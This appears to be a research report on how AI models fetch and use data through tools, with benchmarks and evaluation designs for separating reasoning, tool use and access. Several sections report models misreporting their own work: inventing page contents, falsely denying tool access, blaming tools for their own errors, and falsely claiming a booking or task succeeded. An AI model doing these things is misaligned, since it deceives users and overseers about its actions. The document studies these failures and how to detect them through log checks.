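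In Bronder's earlier trials, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 cases when the code came from a tool result, but in none of 22 when it came from an earlier statement attributed to the model itself. A repeat found 7 of 24 against 0 of 24. So the source of a claim can matter a great deal, even though pasted text and a tool result had nearly the same effect. The 60-trial comparison was limited to one model and one artificial task. Its instructions also told the model to inspect both records, and the text produced the wrong code every time, so a tool result could not have produced it more often.

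For a plain table of figures, the message's label (user or tool) probably matters less than whether the model received the whole table. The label matters more if the page contains instructions.

### Tasks where tools beat pasting

A tool can raise a model's score only on problems the model gets wrong without it. Qwen3-32B solved 91.40% of the word problems by plain reasoning, so a calculator could raise its score by at most 8.60 points but could lower it by up to 91.40. On harder problems, the possible gain is larger than the possible loss.

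*MathConstraint* (2026) tests models on 329 combinatorial puzzles whose solutions must satisfy many conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 18.5% of them without tools and 70.5% when it could run Python in a sandbox. The model had every condition in its prompt both times, so the 52-point gain came from computing, not from finding information. Sonnet gained the most of any model tested. Some others improved only modestly, and access to Python changed the models' ranking. Sonnet may have scored low without tools partly because it reasoned little before answering, since tools partly took the place of longer reasoning.

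Code helps most when a model has to carry out many exact steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3 thinking models on long chains of symbolic steps, where running code kept accuracy from collapsing. When the researchers disabled the code tool but left the model's earlier work in the context window, accuracy on the next step was between 0% and 0.4%. Guessing would have been right about 0.45% of the time, and further attempts didn't help. The larger model often used fewer tokens with code, because the program replaced long written calculations.

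Other tasks involve too much data to paste. Suppose the company publishes every individual sale instead of nine totals, in a file of 200,000 rows. At 20 tokens a row, that is 4 million tokens, four times what the largest Claude context windows hold. A model with the file in its sandbox can write a few lines of Python that add up the column and return the total, without reading the rows or writing out the addition itself.

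Filtering can help even when the data would fit in the context window. A file of 18,000 sales would take up 360,000 tokens. If the sales were spread evenly over the three regions and three months, a question about West in March would concern only 2,000 rows, or 40,000 tokens, and a program can select those rows before the model reads anything. Filtering improves the answer more when the model handles long inputs poorly. GPT-4.1 nano lost most of its accuracy on OpenAI's longer lists of search results, so it would probably benefit far more than GPT-5, which lost hardly any.

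Such a filter can also lose data. If some rows are labeled "W" instead of "West", a program that looks only for "West" will leave them out, and the model's total will be too low.

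## Can a model's own account of what it can reach be trusted?

A user who gets a wrong total, or none at all, will often ask the assistant what went wrong. The assistant may say that it read the page, that it can't open links, or that the site was down. Any of these statements can be false, whatever the real cause of the failure was. With the sales page, the three errors would look like this:

| Error | What the user sees | What is in the log |
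|---|---|---|
| Invented fetch | "According to the page, the total was 1,240" | No fetch, or a fetch that returned no table |
| False denial | "I can't open links" | A working fetch tool on the model's list, but no call to it |
| Misplaced blame | "The company's site seems to be down" | A request for a misspelt address, which the site rejected |

The user can't tell a model's false statements about its tool access from true ones. "I can't open links" is correct on an account without a fetch tool, and a model may write the same words on an account that has one.

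### Summaries of pages that never existed

In *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, Willison (2023) asked ChatGPT, which had no internet access, to summarise articles at four addresses he had made up. It refused two, about Taylor Swift and pandas, as fictional, and a third because it treated the date in the address, March 2023, as being in the future. The fourth address had an earlier date and the words "Taylor-Swift-argues-for-science-education". ChatGPT used the words in the address to invent a detailed summary, including a tweet about a teachers' conference.

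ChatGPT's refusals made its inventions more convincing, and Willison briefly wondered whether it could open pages after all. When he gave it a link to a Google document, it replied that it couldn't access the document and requested the text or a "publicly accessible link", though no link would have helped. GPT-4, then in preview, sometimes correctly replied that it couldn't read live websites and sometimes made up the page's contents.

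In August 2024, Willison added a note that the article was out of date because ChatGPT had gained browsing, and changed "can't" in the title to "couldn't". He warned that other products might still respond as if they had opened links. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of errors by tool-using models, has a category for similar claims, such as reports of a live price or a completed booking when the model had no suitable tool or called no tool.

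### Skipped calls and ignored results

Most assistants now have tools, but a model may leave a working tool unused or disregard its result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured both failures with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model might remember, so an answer with the remembered value shows that the model didn't use the tool's result. The other 250 are control questions that the model should answer directly, although it has the same tools.

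Soni sorts the failures into four categories:

- *Skipped call:* the model needed a tool but made no valid call.
- *Ignored result:* it called the tool but didn't use what came back.
- *Fabricated output:* it called the tool but added invented details to the result.
- *Unnecessary call:* it called a tool for a control question.

A fixed rule and two language models labelled each answer by majority vote. These are the three leading models of the 19 in the ranking, with two others for comparison:

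| | Correct tool use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning | 84.11% | 14.15% | 1.60% | 0.13% | 0.40% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.68% | 12.08% | 4.43% | 0.81% | 0.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

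The first four columns cover the tasks that need a tool, and the last covers the control questions. The top three scores are too close for a firm ranking. On the tasks that needed a tool, skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often ignored the tool's result. Llama-3.1-8B also called tools for almost every control question.

Invented fetches may be more common than the low fabrication rates imply. Soni counts a task as skipped whatever the model writes afterwards, so skipped tasks can include invented values, false denials and sensible questions to the user. Soni left glm-4-9b and mistral-7b out of the ranking. Neither model made a valid call on these tasks, but some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. The harness may have failed to recognise mistral-7b's calls.

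### When the needed tool is missing

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that required a particular tool, such as what time it is in Park Forest Village, but withheld that tool. A model failed if it invented a tool or its output, or misused an irrelevant one. When given no tools, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 34.8% of the questions and Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, failed on 5.1%. Offering an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, raised these rates to 54.7% and 46.6%. An empty tool list seems to be much easier for a model to interpret than a list with only an irrelevant tool.

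Newer models also miss such gaps. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that several models had completed, found the tools that all the successful runs had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks, and a check of a sample suggested that about 95% were truly impossible. They instructed each model to decide first whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 did best but still went ahead on 23.5% of the tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B went ahead on 73.9%. They also checked 100 cases in which a model seemed to have completed an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model had answered without calling any of the required tools, possibly because it remembered the answer from a public test.

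None of these tests counts requests for help as a separate outcome, although asking is often the best response. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) at least separates missing tools that a person could easily replace, such as a calculator for 1 + 1, from those they could not. A missing fetch tool would often belong in the first group, because the user can paste the table.

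### When the tool returns an error or a wrong value

A broken tool may return an error message, or it may return a wrong value that looks normal. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared the two in 1,920 trials with six models. Most trials included one planned fault, and another language model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem in its next message. Agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a silently altered value. They also did so in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% may not be real detection.

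However, no reader could have noticed every altered value. If a tool returned 250 instead of 195 for West in March, nothing else in the sales table would contradict it. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that disturbed tool output was the main weakness of the seven models tested.

What a model tells the user also seems to depend on whether the tool reports an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or gave a false reason for withholding one. No answers were dishonest under the study's main prompt when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. That figure may overstate the danger to users, because it includes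 answers that simply repeated the unusable text.

Across all failure types, the rate was 14.10%. It fell to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Kraishan had tried a more general instruction to check every tool result, and it made no difference. The status line may work better because it gives the model an explicit alternative to answering. But every tool in the benchmark failed, so the test can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data.

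An empty result is harder to judge. In Singh (2026), *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, four older models treated empty or damaged results as real data in 56.6% of their valid responses. The count includes a case where the tool returned an empty field and the model responded that no profile was available for the user. In a real database, that could be the correct conclusion.

Some models still try to answer when a search tool reports that it found nothing. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the articles needed to answer a set of questions and had the tool report that it had no reliable results. On average, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 then responded that they didn't know in 83.7% of cases, up from 24.4% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so in only 3.2%. They answered 39% of the questions correctly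 from memory, and most of their other answers were wrong or hedged. An answer from memory counts as an invented fetch only if the model presents it as something it found. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, did this in 72% of its wrong runs, where its reasoning reported a finding it had never seen.

### Does reasoning training make models more honest about tools?

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it acts. Yin and colleagues found more invented or misused tools in models with this training, and in models with their thinking mode switched on:

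| | No tool offered | Irrelevant tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason before calling tools | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same tool tasks without the reasoning step, its failure rate with no tool offered rose only to 41.4%, so they conclude that the reasoning step is the main source of the increase. However, the version that reasoned also learned the training tasks much better, and a stronger habit of calling tools might explain part of the difference. On the other hand, training on school mathematics, which involved no tools, also raised the failure rates.

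Other results are mixed. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and both groups recovered about equally often. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so it may have missed cases where a model recognised a fault without mentioning it. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning improved two Qwen3.5 models' recognition of impossible tasks by 14.6 points each but worsened the largest one's by 4.7 points. The effect of reasoning therefore seems to depend on the model and its training, and these comparisons don't include the strongest current models.

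### Why models deny access they have

Training can also teach a model to deny having a tool. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a small Qwen3 model that called the supplied tool on all 400 prompts in one test. After training on a mix that included public examples of tool use, it made no call on 374 of them, and in 255 of those cases it said it had no access to the tool. The researchers traced this to several hundred training examples with phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". Once they filtered out such refusals, the model called the tool on all 400 prompts again, but it became worse at declining when no tool suited the request.

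A tool list can also lead a model to deny other abilities. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models simple questions, such as the capital of Australia, with and without a related tool that they didn't need. Accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. When given a weather tool, it could no longer identify an anemometer and said it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models lost almost no accuracy, so tools don't inevitably have this effect.

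Some responses attribute missing data to a policy that doesn't exist. When Singh added a general instruction to protect privacy, the share of such responses rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. Most of these cases involved medical records. An administrator who believed such a response might look for a permission setting when the problem was an empty result.

These errors occur because a model can't inspect its own connections, so what it writes about them comes from the text in its context window and from its training. The context may list a code tool without mentioning that its sandbox has no network. Training happened earlier, often with other tools, and doesn't change when a developer adds or removes one. A model trained on many conversations with assistants that couldn't browse may therefore deny that it can browse, even when it has a tool for it. One trained to search may write as if it had searched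 when it has no search tool. Accurate training text can also go out of date. Articles from 2023 correctly said that ChatGPT couldn't open links, and a model trained on them could repeat this today.

### Blaming the tool

There is less evidence on how often models blame a tool for their own mistakes. Tests that deliberately introduce tool faults can't easily measure this, because the tool really is at fault.

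In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), a user asked an agent about defects at a factory's bonding station. The agent made up an identifier for the station, and the database returned no rows. The agent then reported that the station's quality was excellent, presenting the result of its own bad query as a fact about the factory. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding agent that caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere.

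Other wrong explanations may be reasonable guesses. Anthropic's fetch tool can return the same error code for a mistyped address as for a problem with the site, so a model that mistyped the address of the sales page could blame the site without having seen any evidence to the contrary.

### How to check without trusting the model

The simplest check is to look in the log for a call to the right address and a result that contains the facts in the answer. For the sales page, this means a request for shop.example/sales and a result with all nine figures. If the log is complete and contains no such result, the model didn't get its figures from the page in that run. (Some settings leave fetches out of the log, so a missing call isn't always conclusive.)

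This check is needed even when an agent confidently reports success. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights. It clicked a button, never captured the page that would have shown the result, wrote "Perfect!" and told the user the booking was complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, among agents designed to signal when they had finished, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures on one set of app tasks.

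Users who can't see a log can ask for a detail that can't be guessed from the address and compare the answer with the page in a browser. "What is the page about?" is a poor question because a word like "sales" in the address can give away the answer. Asking for several exact figures is better, though old figures might be in the model's training data or in search results. A tester who controls the page can add a random six-digit number, which a guess would match only about once in a million attempts. Putting the number near the top helps in case the tool cuts off the end of the page.

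Willison suggests a way to test for invented fetches without controlling the site. The tester adds words to a real address, checks that the altered address doesn't lead to a page, and asks the model to summarize it. If the model describes a page, it has invented the content.

A user can check a model's claim that it can't fetch pages by naming the fetch tool and asking the model to use it on a public page. If the page arrives, the claim was false. If the call fails, the logged error is better evidence than the model's explanation. A successful fetch shows only that the tool worked in that run. The model may still skip the call next time, as Soni's top-ranked model did on nearly 12% of the tasks that needed a tool.

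## Which comparisons separate reasoning, tool use and access?

A log can show why one run failed, but not how many failures a missing permission or a weak search causes over hundreds of tasks. Removing one obstacle may only expose another, as when an administrator turns on the network and the model still fails to find the page. To measure the causes separately, a tester gives one model the same questions several times, changes one thing about how the data reaches it each time, and grades every answer the same way.

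BrowseComp-Plus and Mind-ParaWorld compared giving models the data with having them search for it, but these two conditions differ in several ways. Adding intermediate conditions lets evaluators measure each difference separately.

### Six ways to supply the data

For questions like the one about regional sales, the conditions run from no data at all to the restrictions of real use:

1. *No data.* The model gets the question without a table, a link or any tools.
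2. *Pasted data.* The user's message contains the table.
3. *Tool result.* The tester writes a finished fetch into the conversation, so the model reads the same text under a different label and has nothing left to fetch.
4. *Known location.* The model gets the link, a working fetch tool and permission to open the page.
5. *Open search.* The model gets no link. It has search and fetch tools that can reach every page it needs.
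6. *Real-use permissions.* The model has the same search task and tools, but with the network rules, logins and approvals of the account where people will use it.

| Conditions compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No data and pasted data | How much the data adds to what the model can remember or guess |
| Pasted data and tool result | The effect of the label, the text's place in the conversation and the tool descriptions |
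| Tool result and known location | Skill in calling the tool, plus any damage to the text on the way |
| Known location and open search | Skill in finding the right page and rejecting the wrong ones |
| Open search and real-use permissions | What the access rules cost this model |

The no-data condition reveals questions whose answers are too easy to guess. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents that take measurements in simulated experiments, includes a similar check. The best single answer an agent could give without experimenting would be close enough in only 4% of cases on average.

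The text should look exactly the same in the tool-result condition as in the pasted one. If a tester pasted the sales as a sentence but had a tool return them as a table, a difference in the model's answers could come from either the format or the tool label. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave models a summary of a user's preferences, either in the user's message or as a tool result. Because tool results usually look like database records, the researchers also tested a user message with the summary inside record-style tags. Even with the format matched, models more often followed the preference without mentioning it when it came from a tool, and the difference was statistically clear for 14 of 15 models.

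The instructions should also stay the same across conditions. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) changed only the part of the prompt that lists the tools, so that better wording in one condition couldn't be mistaken for a better tool. One fixed wording may still favour some conditions. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that comparisons were most stable across wordings when the researchers supplied the tool's report directly, and less so when models had to call the tool. Trying several wordings is therefore worthwhile, at least in the conditions with tools.

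A model may also ignore a tool that the tester has switched on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) excludes from its comparison a task that ran for 41 turns without one call to the search tool under test, because the runs with and without the tool had effectively received the same treatment. Excluding such runs makes sense when measuring what a tool contributes once a model uses it. In the sequence above they should be kept, because the known-location condition also tests whether the model decides to call the tool.

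### Two of these steps in practice

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test of a single step. Its models answered multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry and writes long reports. The researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions, stopped each at its first successful simulation, and continued it in two ways, once with the report in the tool result and once with a table of contents there instead, so that the model had to open the sections it wanted. The change from the first version to the second is roughly the step from a tool result to a known location.

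GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with the report in view and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points. The simulation was the same in both cases, so poorer chemistry can't explain the loss. In separate full runs, the model often skipped the report and read a file it had asked PHREEQC to write, which gave the same values with more digits. On one question GPT-5.1, which also did this, read a pH of 2.75065 in its own file and chose 2.750. The report gave the correct option, 2.751. An instruction to round properly didn't help, but an instruction to answer from the report restored GPT-5.2's earlier accuracy. Most of the loss was therefore a tool-use failure that a tester could easily have mistaken for bad arithmetic.

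The effect of moving to real-use permissions is harder to isolate. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, gave four OpenAI models eighteen customer-service tasks under three access arrangements, with the same standard for success. The models completed 83% of the tasks on average when they held the tools, and 74% when they had to ask one simulated colleague who held them all. The average fell to 45% when six colleagues each held some of the tools and none announced what they could do.

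Hsu and Lu point out that going from one colleague to six also changed several other things. The colleagues refused requests outside their own area and never referred the model to anyone else, and each was a language model that could make mistakes. The 29-point fall therefore cannot be attributed to a single cause. For the sales assistant, a cleaner comparison would change only the account settings and keep the tools, their descriptions and the instructions the same.

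### Adding irrelevant data

A second pasted condition can add distractors like those a model finds in an open search, up to about the same total length. Ideally, these are pages the model opened during its own searches.

The difference between the two pasted conditions estimates how much the model's performance drops when it has to pick out the right data but doesn't have to search for it. The distractors should be realistic, such as a table of the same company's sales from the previous year, because random text is easy to ignore.

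### Proving that each task can be done

A model's failure at a task is not evidence of poor skill if nobody could have completed the task with the same permissions. The tester therefore needs to confirm that a person or script can complete each task with the same tools and rules as the model.

The script has to get the answer from the sales page, because a script that simply prints 1,290 would pass the grader even if the page were offline. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that a reference solution investigate the system before answering, as an agent would. *ContractBench* (2026) admits a task only after a scripted solution passes it, and its scripts passed all ten versions of all 33 tasks. *HERA* (2026) uses a separate solver that is given only the public instructions and tools. It then replays the solver's run from the start and checks that the grader rejects wrong or incomplete outcomes.

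A script that passes with full permissions may still fail with the account's actual permissions, so the tester has to run it again with those settings. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) labels each task with the minimum permissions it needs and runs scripted checks to confirm that the environment enforces them. Such labels let a tester predict, before running any model, which tasks an account's settings will block.

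A successful run proves that a task is possible, but a task can also be possible when a run fails. A PHREEQC user with eight years' experience tried 75 of Zhang, Chundur and colleagues' questions and got 60 right. On 13 of the other 15, the user's simulation matched none of the options, although the researchers had already reproduced every answer in PHREEQC. To show that a task is impossible, the tester has to find a rule that blocks every route, such as a list of allowed hosts that leaves out the only site with the figures.

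Scripts can also miss faults in the task itself. Replaying the correct operations gave the right final result for all eighteen of Hsu and Lu's tasks, but an audit after their first batch of runs found eight tasks in which the simulated customer's information didn't match the original. They had to repeat 384 runs.

### An invented example with 200 tasks

Suppose a tester runs one model on 200 tasks like the sales question, all of which a script has solved with full permissions. The figures here are invented.

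| Condition | Correct out of 200 | Share | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 10 | 5% | |
| Pasted data | 180 | 90% | +85 points |
| Tool result | 172 | 86% | −4 points |
| Known location | 160 | 80% | −6 points |
| Open search | 120 | 60% | −20 points |
| Real-use permissions | 70 | 35% | −25 points |

The model scores 55 points lower in real use than with pasted data. Removing every restriction in the account settings would recover only 25 of those points, which a reader couldn't tell from the two scores alone. Of the other 30 points, the model loses 20 in finding the page, 6 in fetching a page whose address it already has, and 4 in receiving the text as a tool result.

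If the model also got 164 tasks right when the pasted data included distractors, selecting the data would lower its score by 8 points. Perhaps 12 of the 20 points lost in open search would then be due to the search itself. That estimate assumes that distractors lower the score equally whether a user pastes them or the model finds them, which may not be true.

The scripted run helps show which failures in the last step come from access. Suppose that under the restrictions the model fails 54 tasks it had solved in open search and solves 4 it had failed. If the script, run with the real permissions, also fails on 47 of the 54, those 47 are probably access failures. The script succeeds on the other 7, so a permitted route existed and the model didn't take it.

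### Is a four-point loss real?

Models often give different answers to the same question in different runs, so a small difference in scores between conditions may be due to chance. Because every condition uses the same tasks, the tester can compare results task by task. Suppose the model solved 12 tasks only with pasted data and 4 only with the tool result. The other 184 tasks came out the same both times, so they don't help show which condition is better.

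If the label made no difference, each of the 16 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ = 5,034 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08.

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 gains among 16 changes. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the tester hasn't shown that the label matters. A common approximate version of this test gives 0.046 for the same counts, which is below the threshold. The tester should therefore choose the test before seeing the results. If 400 tasks had produced 24 losses and 8 gains, the exact p would have been 0.007.

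The last step clearly reduced the number of tasks the model solved, from 120 to 70. Even if none of those 70 were among the original 120, which is the weakest evidence these totals allow, p would be about 0.0004.

The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the changes are independent. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 24 tasks in two ways, either giving them the final information at the start or correcting it partway through. In 52 of the 360 pairs of runs, the model succeeded without the correction and failed with it, while in 20 it did the opposite. The calculation would exaggerate the certainty of this result because each task appears in fifteen pairs, so one badly designed task could affect many of them.

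Running several tests also makes a false alarm more likely. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, offers a standard correction, Holm's method. With four tests, the tester multiplies the smallest p by four, the next by three, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Suppose the step to a known location came from 20 losses and 8 gains, which gives p ≈ 0.036. That would be the third smallest p of the four, so it would be doubled to 0.07. The tester would stop there, and only the drops of 20 and 25 points would count as significant.

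A step may lower success even if its measured effect fails such a test. Hsu and Lu decided before running their models not to treat an uncertain result as evidence of no effect. For two of their models, dividing the tools among six colleagues lowered success by 11 points, with a margin of error of more than 20. The true loss could have been zero or as much as 30 points.

### Repeated runs and equal budgets

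Repeating each condition shows how much scores vary when the setup stays the same. GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and 76.6% in two runs of the PHREEQC questions with the full report supplied. That 5.7-point gap is larger than the 4-point step in the invented example.

A simple approach is to average each task's runs within a condition and then compare the averages task by task, because three runs of 200 tasks don't amount to 600 separate tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons and for questions that belong to related groups. The conditions should run close together in time, in case a provider updates its model. Hsu and Lu ran all the arrangements of a task in sequence and rotated the order, so that no arrangement always came first.

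Limits on steps, tokens and time can by themselves create a gap in scores between conditions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 50.0% of the PHREEQC questions correctly with the report supplied and 27.8% with the table of contents. It used up its 24 steps without answering on 80 of the 158 questions with the table of contents, compared with 33 with the report. When it submitted a readable answer, it was right more than 90% of the time in both conditions, so its lower score with the table of contents came mostly from unfinished runs.

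All conditions should have the same limits and the same setting for how long the model reasons. A limit that is generous for a pasted table may be too tight for a search, so the tester should base it on what the search needs and report how many runs reach it. Hsu and Lu allowed 300 turns and their longest run used 150, so the turn limit can't have caused any failures. If the real product has a tight limit, the tester can add a condition with that limit.

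### A formula for the final score

A simple formula shows how the causes combine:

S = afc + (1 − af)m

- S is the chance of a correct answer in real use.
- a is the chance that the rules grant access to the data.
- f is the chance that the model obtains the data, given access.
- c is the chance that it answers correctly, given the data.
- m is the chance that it answers correctly without the data.

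With invented values of a = 0.7, f = 0.8, c = 0.9 and m = 0.05, the data arrives in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of runs. The score is

S = 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.504 + 0.022 ≈ 0.53.

The formula can also help us decide what to fix. Granting access every time would raise S to 0.73, perfect fetching to about 0.65, and perfect reasoning to only 0.58. These predictions assume that changing one value does not affect the others.

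Zhang, Chundur and colleagues used a similar formula for their PHREEQC runs. They multiplied the chances that the model's simulation produced the right value, that the model saw it, and that it then answered correctly. To this they added the share of answers that were right even though the model hadn't seen the value. On the numerical questions, GPT-5.2 scored 11.4 points lower in the runs with the table of contents than in a run with the full report. The researchers attributed 7.7 of those points to wrong answers after the model had seen the value, and 2.5 to values it never saw.

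### Why successful fetches can mislead

The share of correct answers among the logged runs in which the data arrived may overestimate c. The tasks whose pages are easy to find may also have easy questions.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 tasks are easy and 100 are hard. The model obtains the data for 90 easy tasks and answers 81 correctly (90%). It obtains the data for only 30 hard tasks and answers 18 correctly (60%). From the logs, c = 99/120, or 82.5%. If the tester pasted the data for all 200 tasks and the model kept the same accuracy in each group, it would get 90 + 60 = 150 right, or 75%. The 82.5% is correct for the runs in which the data arrived, but a company that used it to predict the benefit of perfect fetching would overestimate that benefit.

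The bias can also make tools look worse than they are. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a model could choose whether to use image tools. On all three tests, its error rate was higher on questions where it used tools than on those where it didn't, mainly because it used them on harder questions.

Pasting the data for every task avoids this selection. The no-data condition also gives an estimate of m for every task. That estimate may be too high, because *LiveBrowseComp* found that models gave far fewer correct answers from memory after a fruitless search.

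### The order of the steps matters

The share of a loss attributed to each cause can depend on which cause the tester removes first. In the formula, granting full access first raises S by 20 points, and perfect fetching then adds 17. In the opposite order, perfect fetching adds 12 points and full access then adds 25.5. Both orders end at 0.90, but each improvement adds more when the other is already in place.

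Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues found a much stronger effect of this kind. They asked GPT-5.2 to translate 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested all eight combinations of three tools. Without tools, 19.75% of the translations were faithful. Adding a search tool raised this by 13.25 points to 33.00%, and then adding feedback from Lean's compiler raised it to 62.00%. Compiler feedback alone raised it to 61.25%, and adding search after that contributed only 0.75 points. The gain from search therefore depends on whether the model already has compiler feedback, probably because the compiler's error messages provide much of the same information.

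In the 200-task example, a tester could check for order effects by adding a condition in which the model has the link but works under the real permission rules. Suppose it solved 100 tasks. The rules would lower the score by 30 points when the model has the link, compared with 25 when it has to search. Searching would lower the score by 15 points under the real rules instead of 20. To report a single figure for each cause, the tester could average over the possible orders, which gives 27.5 points for the rules and 17.5 for search. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues used the same kind of average, called a Shapley value, to divide up the losses they measured. A company that has already decided to use open search needs only the 25-point figure.

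### Frozen copies of web pages

If the sales page changes between two conditions, the tester may mistake the change for an effect of the tools. A frozen copy prevents this. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, describe an evaluation framework with an offline mode, which replaces live web access with saved pages. They collected the reference pages for two sets of research questions, checked them by hand and ran the same models both ways:

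| Test and model | Live web | Frozen pages |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL Web Search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research, Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research, GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

The logs show that the live web caused some of the failures. One question asked for the current headmaster of a British school. The school's website blocked the model's requests, and the other pages it found sometimes named the person due to take over. When the model used the frozen collection, which included the school's own page, it answered correctly.

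*UniACE* warns that these gaps don't isolate the effect of a changing web, because the frozen collection also contained different pages in a cleaner form. In one example, a live Wikipedia page had about 13,000 characters, much of it menus, while a frozen Forbes record had 176. The frozen condition therefore gave the models some of the advantages of pasted data.

Saved pages can be wrong or incomplete too. That Forbes record was for a question about China's richest billionaire, and the expected answer was Zhang Yiming. But in the record, Zhang is described as having "moved up to second place", so it doesn't support the answer on its own. Testers should use the frozen copies, not their memory of the pages, to check that each task can be done.

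The tester can keep the form of the data constant by saving exactly what the fetch tool returned, including menus, and using that text in every condition from pasted data onward. The open-search condition also needs a fixed document collection and search engine, as in BrowseComp-Plus. Under real-use permissions, the harness can return the saved page when the rules allow access and the recorded error when they don't. A few live runs are still useful, because saved pages can't show how often a website will refuse later requests.

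### A version with three conditions

The full sequence is expensive. With 200 tasks run three times each, six conditions take 3,600 runs, and the version with distractors adds another 600. A tester with a smaller budget can keep three conditions: pasted data, open search with full permissions, and open search with the permissions the model would have in real use.

In the invented example, these would give 180, 120 and 70 correct answers. The 30-point loss between the first two scores combines the effects of delivery, fetching and search, and the 25-point loss between the second and third comes from the access rules. The tester can read a sample of logs from the open search to see whether the model mostly failed to find the page or mishandled it afterwards. Dropping the no-data condition is safest when the figures are new or the tester has altered them, because the model can't remember them.

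Fewer tasks may be enough if the expected losses are large. With 50 tasks, 14 losses and 2 gains give p ≈ 0.004. But p can't fall below 0.05 unless at least six tasks change, and if only six change, they must all change in the same direction. With 50 tasks, this test therefore can't confirm a net loss smaller than 12 percentage points.

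## How should failed runs be classified and counted?

Testers can measure how much each obstacle lowers a model's score by running the same tasks under several conditions. But many have only one batch of logs and must work out from it why each run failed. Their labels affect the score, which falls if they count a crashed sandbox as a wrong answer and rises if they count a wrong answer as a crash and leave it out.

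### Do tool errors cause half of all failures?

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that testers can't trust agent scores without reading the logs. They write that in many evaluations tool-use errors account for "upwards of 50%" of failed tasks, and they list these errors among the environmental barriers that make models look less capable than they are. The two studies they cite don't show that better access would prevent half of all failures.

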